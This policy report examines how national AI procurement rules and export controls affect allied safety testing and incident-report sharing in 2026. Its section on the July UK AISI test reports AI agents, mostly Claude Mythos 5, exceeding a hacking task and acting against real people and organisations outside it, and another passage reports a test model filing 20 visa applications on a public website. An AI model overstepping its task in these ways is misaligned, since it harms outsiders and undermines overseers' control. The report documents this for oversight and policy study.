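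A country that buys such a package becomes less likely to develop a separate national market, and it imports any safeguards or weaker practices built into the American products. The packages also give allied developers little influence over what Americans use, because a French or Canadian company can't reach American customers by supplying part of one. Combined with a preference for American AI at home, the programme would keep trade flowing mostly from the United States to other countries.

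Foreign customers could still ask for safeguards that later reach Americans. But a government that has bought everything from chips to applications from one group of companies has less power to insist on them, because it can't easily switch suppliers.

It's hard to measure what the programme adds. Nvidia and OpenAI were already selling large packages to foreign governments, and many of those deals might have happened without federal support.

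### The June withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government did more to discourage allied buyers from relying on American AI than any purchasing rule had. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from others, so on 12 June it withdrew the models worldwide. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The models became available again on 1 July.

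The reported reason was the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The same ability can help defenders, so losing access could have left an allied hospital or power company less able to protect itself. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are based in Britain, argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, keep open-weight models as a backup and pool resources with neighbours. They don't think most countries can afford to train leading models themselves.

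There is less evidence about what buyers did next. The interruption lasted 19 days, too short for most public bodies to hold a tender, and Synergy's European figures end before it began. Some moves that look like responses to the suspension came before it. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that the Commission had presented its technology sovereignty package nine days earlier. The Cohere deal and the Commission's sovereign cloud contract both dated from April.

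Spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure was also growing for other reasons, and the research firm Gartner forecast that it would rise 35.6% worldwide in 2026, to $80 billion, according to iStart. American companies sell sovereign clouds too, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean customers are leaving them.

The British government, at least, continued to work with the Americans on safety. The two countries' institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 about three weeks after Anthropic restored access. This suggests that a sudden loss of supply doesn't necessarily end cooperation between public bodies, although in this case both governments were worried about the model being tested, which was Chinese.

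Export controls and purchasing rules can divide a market in different ways. A purchasing rule limits what public bodies may buy, while the June order cut off both private companies and public bodies that wanted to keep buying. The order briefly closed the entire foreign market for the two products, far more than the 22% threshold in the earlier worked example of a developer's choice. A developer that expected this to happen often would have less reason to adopt a safety practice for foreign customers.

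Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing public and private buyers. If European banks and manufacturers, which the proposed purchasing rules don't yet cover, replace American models as quickly as ministries do, the likely cause is fear of another withdrawal. If mainly ministries switch, and only after the European rules take effect, the rules are a better explanation. The comparison won't separate the effects completely, because a government that has lost access once may respond with a stricter preference.

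### Division from chips to applications

The market is least divided in chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI systems. They treat the US and China as the only producers, which leaves every other ally dependent on one of them. Japan's Rapidus and France's SiPearl, which designs processors, might eventually reduce that dependence. But Warso and Irion point out that the EU's proposed sovereignty assessment leaves out hardware, so a European cloud that runs on Nvidia chips could still qualify for the highest level.

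| Layer | National supply in allied countries | Announced or proposed | Demand that present or proposed rules could close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very little outside the US, apart from manufacturing in South Korea | New chip companies in Japan and France | Almost none; the European levels exclude hardware |
| Cloud | About 15% of the European market | European target of 30% by 2035 | About 1.4% of the EU market at levels 3 and 4, or 4.2% if level 2 also excludes foreign companies |
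| Models | National developers in France, Canada, India and South Korea, often with foreign chips or base models | More state-backed models | US government purchases that the October clause covers; no comparable EU ban |
| Applications | Products for local languages and public services | Preference for EU value in public tenders | No fixed share; up to 15 of 120 points in a tender |

Only the American clause was in force by December 2026, and foreign developers probably had few sales to lose under it. The European percentages describe what could happen if Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal without major changes.

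Applications are the easiest layer for national companies to enter, because these companies can build on someone else's model. Sarvam's voice assistants, for example, process Indian users' speech on servers in India. The filters and checks that companies add to applications could therefore become more national while most of the underlying models still come from a few developers.

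## Shared evaluations and incident reports between allied countries

Allied countries still buy most of their advanced AI from American companies, so nobody has yet seen how a divided market affects the exchange of safety information. But in September 2026 news broke that the US government had restricted British testing of American models, and in October it reportedly relented. British customers showed no sign of changing what they bought in between. Foreign testers evidently depend on both the developer and its home government.

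### What the government institutes do together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that test AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members dropped the word "safety" from its name and made the UK coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

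Members have published three rounds of joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each institute's role in them. The US, the UK and Singapore led the first round, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks on their own. The US took part in the first two rounds but not the third. Adan and colleagues found no later round.

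The second round shows what institutes in different countries can offer one another. Singapore ran the models in ten languages on its own platform, while other institutes supplied people who could judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) analyzes nine of the languages separately, from Cantonese to Telugu. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions, which a tester who read only English would have missed.

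In the third round, institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages and used other language models to score the agents' actions, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Adan and colleagues report that these judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An unsafe agent could therefore pass in languages where few of a developer's own staff can check the results. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, doesn't belong to the network.

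Some institutes had much more control over the tests than others. The institutes that led each round also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both later rounds, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any round. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran and scored them. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain why some institutes ran models and others didn't, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

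These tests depended little on trade. The pilot used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, so an institute could test it without asking Meta, even if no one in its country had bought anything. Trade is more likely to matter for models that developers haven't released.

The US stayed in the network after missing the third round. Its institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the institute says it aims to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the testing practices the members agreed on reflect many of its own efforts. The US therefore has a reason to take part even without access to foreign models, because other countries may adopt American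 methods.

The network finished its first guide to good testing around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities. In a separate article, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. Anyone can adopt this advice, but it doesn't give a tester in Ottawa the results of an American test or a model to run.

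### Why a developer admits a foreign tester

The British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, which is one reason for a developer to give it access.

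*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers systems for testing at several stages of development, along with versions it had not made public and internal security information. Their attempts to get around early safeguards led Anthropic to change its defences. A government tester may also know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company can't find out for itself.

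A developer may also have commercial motives for cooperating. British ministries might be more willing to buy a model that a British institute has examined, and cooperation might persuade Parliament that a testing law is unnecessary. But testing can delay a release, sensitive material can leak, and the findings may embarrass the developer.

Let *v* be the value of the tester's findings to the developer, *g* the commercial goodwill it gains in the tester's country, *c* the cost of the test, and *h* the cost of displeasing its own government. The developer admits the tester if

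*v* + *g* > *c* + *h*

Suppose *v* = 8, *g* = 5, *c* = 6 and *h* = 0, in millions of dollars. If a preference rule closes most of the tester's home market and *g* falls to 1, the developer still admits the tester, because *v* + *g* is 9, which is more than *c*. The developer would admit a weaker tester with *v* = 3 before the rule, when *v* + *g* is 8, but not after it, when the sum is 4. If the developer's own government objects strongly enough to raise *h* to 10, the developer refuses even the stronger tester, with or without the preference rule.

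A law can require developers to give evaluators access instead of relying on their goodwill. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse it access. But this power covers only models placed on the EU market. Britain could pass a similar law, as some critics of voluntary testing want, but its force would depend on how much developers wanted British customers. Dividing the market along national lines would therefore weaken compulsory testing more than voluntary testing.

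### What Britain and Anthropic published about the July test

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking ability. Some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. A week later, the institute published its *Incident Report* and a full technical report. It disclosed that it had run the test 122 times on several models and found this behaviour in 10 runs. It also disclosed that some of its own decisions had contributed, such as giving the models open internet access and switching off some safety filters.

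The institute also worked with GitHub, the American website where many programmers store their code, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident that an outside company, Irregular, had found while testing OpenAI's models.

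Most of the British runs that went wrong involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On 23 October the institute and the company each published its own analysis of the model's conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers transcripts from the nine Mythos 5 runs, out of 43, in which the model exceeded its task. The British government had thus given an American company detailed records of a failure.

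The British side published a summary, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. For the report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation and also ran it on other companies' models, where they found similar problems. They advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. A developer in Toronto or Paris can apply that advice to its own tests without any agreement with Britain or Anthropic.

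Both organisations changed their practice. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking tests. According to Ticong, Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. The pause was sensible, but it temporarily reduced testing by outsiders.

This is one of the best public examples of an exchange of incident information. Less than three months after the event, anyone could read two analyses of it from organisations with different interests. Trade explains little of this exchange, because Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, and the British institute was therefore testing a product that had no general British market.

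### The model Britain did not get

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access.

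A possible reason emerged later that month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

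| Model | Who could use it | Did the British institute test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos preview, April 2026 | Approved partners | Yes, and it published results |
| Mythos 5 | Selected American organisations | Yes, in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Yes, before release |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Selected American organisations | Not before release |

If the British institute's access depended only on where a model was available, it should have had the same access to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic restricted both to American users. British customers even had a stake in Mythos 5.1 because, as Ticong notes, it shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available on the same day.

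The White House request fits the facts better than another possible explanation, that Anthropic was annoyed by the embarrassing report the institute had published four weeks before the release. The institute had caught OpenAI's agents misbehaving as well, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra. That access needn't contradict the White House explanation, because the US government could have tested the model first. However, Anthropic hasn't publicly explained its decision, and nobody has established exactly when the request was made.

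A rule that the home government must test first can do harm even if it only delays foreign testers. Suppose a developer allows four weeks for outside testing and American officials use three of them. The British institute then has one week left, and if it finds a serious fault, the developer probably won't have time to fix it before launch. Ticong makes the related point that a later review can still find problems, but only once safeguards have become harder to change.

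Market size alone doesn't explain Europe's access either. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Britain got access earlier, though its market is much smaller than the EU's. ENISA is not a specialist AI institute, so expertise may account for some of the difference.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, called the episode "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, worried that safety would suffer and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If Brundage is right, making British testers wait also disadvantages American users.

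### Private evaluators and American auditors

Developers also hire private evaluators or give them access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

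METR had already worked on a separate set of incidents in Anthropic's own testing. The agreement for that work ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let employees share confidential information, according to Anthropic. A government institute in another country would probably find it harder to get such terms, because confidential information that reaches a government may be subject to its disclosure laws or interest its spies.

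OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI evidently doesn't reserve outside testing for organisations with American roots, since Apollo Research began in London and Irregular in Israel. Anthropic's choice of METR is weak evidence either way.

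Nationality could still matter, whatever the terms of these contracts. The export order of June 2026 covered foreigners living in the US, and another like it could cut off a British assessor working inside OpenAI.

The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, could create many more such jobs. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The reported terms on auditors cover only whether and when companies hire them, so a Canadian or British firm could presumably qualify. If Washington later insisted on American auditors, allied countries would lose a source of expertise, because auditors can apply what they learn at one developer when they assess another. All six companies are American, so the commitments don't cover developers such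 as Mistral or Cohere.

### Who must report an incident, and to whom

Governments have begun to require reports from developers, but mostly to themselves. The table sets out the main rules.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom, and when | Could an allied government receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | EU AI Office, without undue delay | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
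| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | State emergency office, within 15 days | No foreign recipient named; may go to the US government |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Large developers | A state office, within 72 hours | No direct route |
| White House directive, October 2026 | AI companies | US government | At Washington's discretion |
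| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody; a voluntary template | Whichever body adopts it | Yes, if both countries choose to share |

The EU has the clearest legal route for sharing confidential information with an ally. Article 78 of the AI Act generally protects the confidentiality of what companies submit, but it lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement that keeps it secret. Under such an arrangement, the AI Office could tell Japan about a serious incident at an American developer, though the article doesn't require it to.

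A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report may be little more than a notice that something has happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shortens its incident-reporting deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials may pass reports to the federal government, among others, but the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the state's emergency office must also produce an anonymised annual summary of the reports. A British official could learn from the summary that a certain type of incident was increasing, but probably couldn't use it to check whether a particular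 British system had the same fault.

The Californian and EU definitions of a reportable incident leave a large gap. California's list of critical incidents mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's definition depends largely on serious harm. The British test in July took place during an evaluation and caused no real-world harm, so probably neither law would have required a report. The year's most informative public exchange happened because a government institute chose to publish.

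In October, a White House task force required AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models, according to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this incident prompted the task force's first action.

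*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force's statement specified no penalties, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report. The task force treats reporting as a matter of national security, which could make companies take it more seriously but could also lead officials to classify reports that foreign developers would find useful.

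Older arrangements for sharing information about cyber threats are also at risk. The US law behind much of this sharing was about to expire in December when the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information. Without it, a company's lawyers might advise it to share less, even with American partners.

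The OECD's 2025 framework addresses the more basic problem that incident reports from different countries don't record the same information. It lists 29 items that a report might cover, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved, and treats seven of them as essential. If Canada and Japan both used it, an analyst could count similar incidents in both countries, provided that both collected incident reports.

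Incident reporting is also still rare worldwide. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public arrangements in 24 countries. It lists its team as mostly Chinese researchers, with contributors from Europe and elsewhere. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A domestic-preference rule would therefore have no fairly stable arrangement to interrupt in most of them.

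### What competing developers tell one another

Companies share some information directly with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the member companies announced an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts at misuse, and capabilities of concern. For example, if one member found a prompt that defeated its filters, it could warn the others before criminals tried it on their models.

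All six companies are American, but the forum's published criteria don't mention nationality. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to the forum's work. The forum originally defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition would exclude any company that was some way behind, whether it was Cohere, Mistral or an American company.

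A preference rule could therefore help or harm a national developer's chances. Public contracts might pay for a French developer to reach the frontier, where it would find flaws and face attacks that it could report to the others. But if ministries had no alternative supplier, the developer might have less reason to improve. If it fell behind, it would also have less to report.

American companies might still hold back warnings from a new member if they thought it would pass them to its government. Microsoft gave Chinese companies less notice of software flaws for that reason. A national champion that sells mainly to one state could easily raise the same suspicion, even in an allied country.

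Google is a partial exception to the national pattern. Google DeepMind has many researchers in London, so a warning shared among American companies may reach people working in Britain, but the British government has no right to see it.

### The December cryptography findings

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

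The US then briefed Britain. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it involved algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat. The discovery does not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

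None of this was an AI incident in the usual legal sense, because the models had done useful work and nobody had reported any harm. A developer could follow every incident rule in the table without telling an ally that its model had found a way to weaken the ally's encryption.

Britain was probably told because it has shared signals intelligence with the US since the 1940s and has government cryptographers who can judge a mathematical claim. British and American networks also rely on much of the same cryptography, so an unrepaired weakness in British networks could expose American secrets. Britain's purchases of AI probably had little to do with the decision. Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the same intelligence alliance. France, Germany and Japan don't, though they also buy American AI and the US may brief them by other means.

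Britain's briefing also differed from a shared evaluation. The companies have a good reason to withhold their methods, since attackers could use them before organisations have replaced the weak algorithms. But a French developer with its own powerful model can't use the public statement to test whether the model could find the same weaknesses. Two American companies found these weaknesses separately, so others may well do the same, and some may not know what to look for or whom to warn.

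Washington had a head start. On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. An ally that received no private briefing would have learned of the problem at the earliest from the NSA's notice, which gave no explanation.

### Lost leverage or gained expertise

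On one reading, a foreign institute loses influence over AI developers when its country stops buying their products. An American developer with no British customers has less reason to fear a British testing law and little use for a certificate from a British institute. The institute could also lose influence when one government controls the tests, as under GSA's drafts, which let agencies keep their benchmarks secret. A British tester with no access to the model or the American results would have to rely on published summaries.

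So far, there is only limited evidence for this. The British institute tested Mythos 5 when few Britons, if any, could use it, and lost access to the next version without any reported fall in trade. But these few cases all come from a period when British customers were buying plenty of other American AI. Anthropic may have given the institute access to a product it didn't sell in Britain because it wanted to keep selling its other products there. The leverage could come from the whole commercial relationship, which no ally has yet ended.

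On the opposite reading, a country with its own developers becomes a more useful partner. Its engineers learn to train and test advanced models, and some later work for the national institute. Its government also has more to trade than one that only buys models. For example, France could let American testers examine a French model before release if French testers could do the same with an American one.

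The joint tests don't show that expertise requires a national developer. Singapore and the UK led the most recent round, although neither has a domestically owned company among the leading developers. Australia, which also lacks one, ran tests in two rounds. Canada has Cohere, but there is no record that the Canadian institute ran any models. France and South Korea have national developers and ran models in the third round. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, and running a joint test is only a rough measure of skill.

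Britain's institute built its expertise mainly by hiring. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has drawn top technical staff into government despite paying less than companies. Many such people are in London because American-owned developers have offices there. A preference rule that kept those offices open would harm the institute less than one that led developers to close them, even if both rules had the same effect on purchases.

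The two readings might apply to different countries. A strong institute can survive the loss of its country's market because developers want its findings, as in the case above where *v* was 8. A weaker one depends on the market, and a national developer would take years to build its expertise. Neither kind can do much if Washington tells American companies not to cooperate. In September, neither the British institute's skills nor Britain's purchases were enough.

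To tell the readings apart, a researcher could record each major model release, the institutes that tested it beforehand, and the date each received it, along with the developer's sales in each institute's country, the institute's staff and budget, and any request from the developer's home government. If the European purchasing law takes effect and shifts ministries towards European suppliers, France and Britain would make a useful comparison. If French testers then started to get American models later than British testers did, with no change in either institute's staff or in American policy, that would be good evidence that France had lost leverage.

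The second reading would have support if Mistral grew through public contracts and American institutes then started asking for French test methods, or offered early access in exchange for access to Mistral's models. In that case, the national developer would have given France something to exchange. The researcher would still have to check that French testers hadn't improved simply because their budget had grown.

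Incident reports need to be counted separately, because an institute could keep its access to models while hearing less about failures. The EU's AI Office could publish how many reports it passes to foreign regulators each year without revealing their contents. American agencies could do the same for tests they run under GSA's clause. For evaluations, developers hold much of the missing information. They often name their outside testers when they release a model, and would only have to add the date each tester got access.
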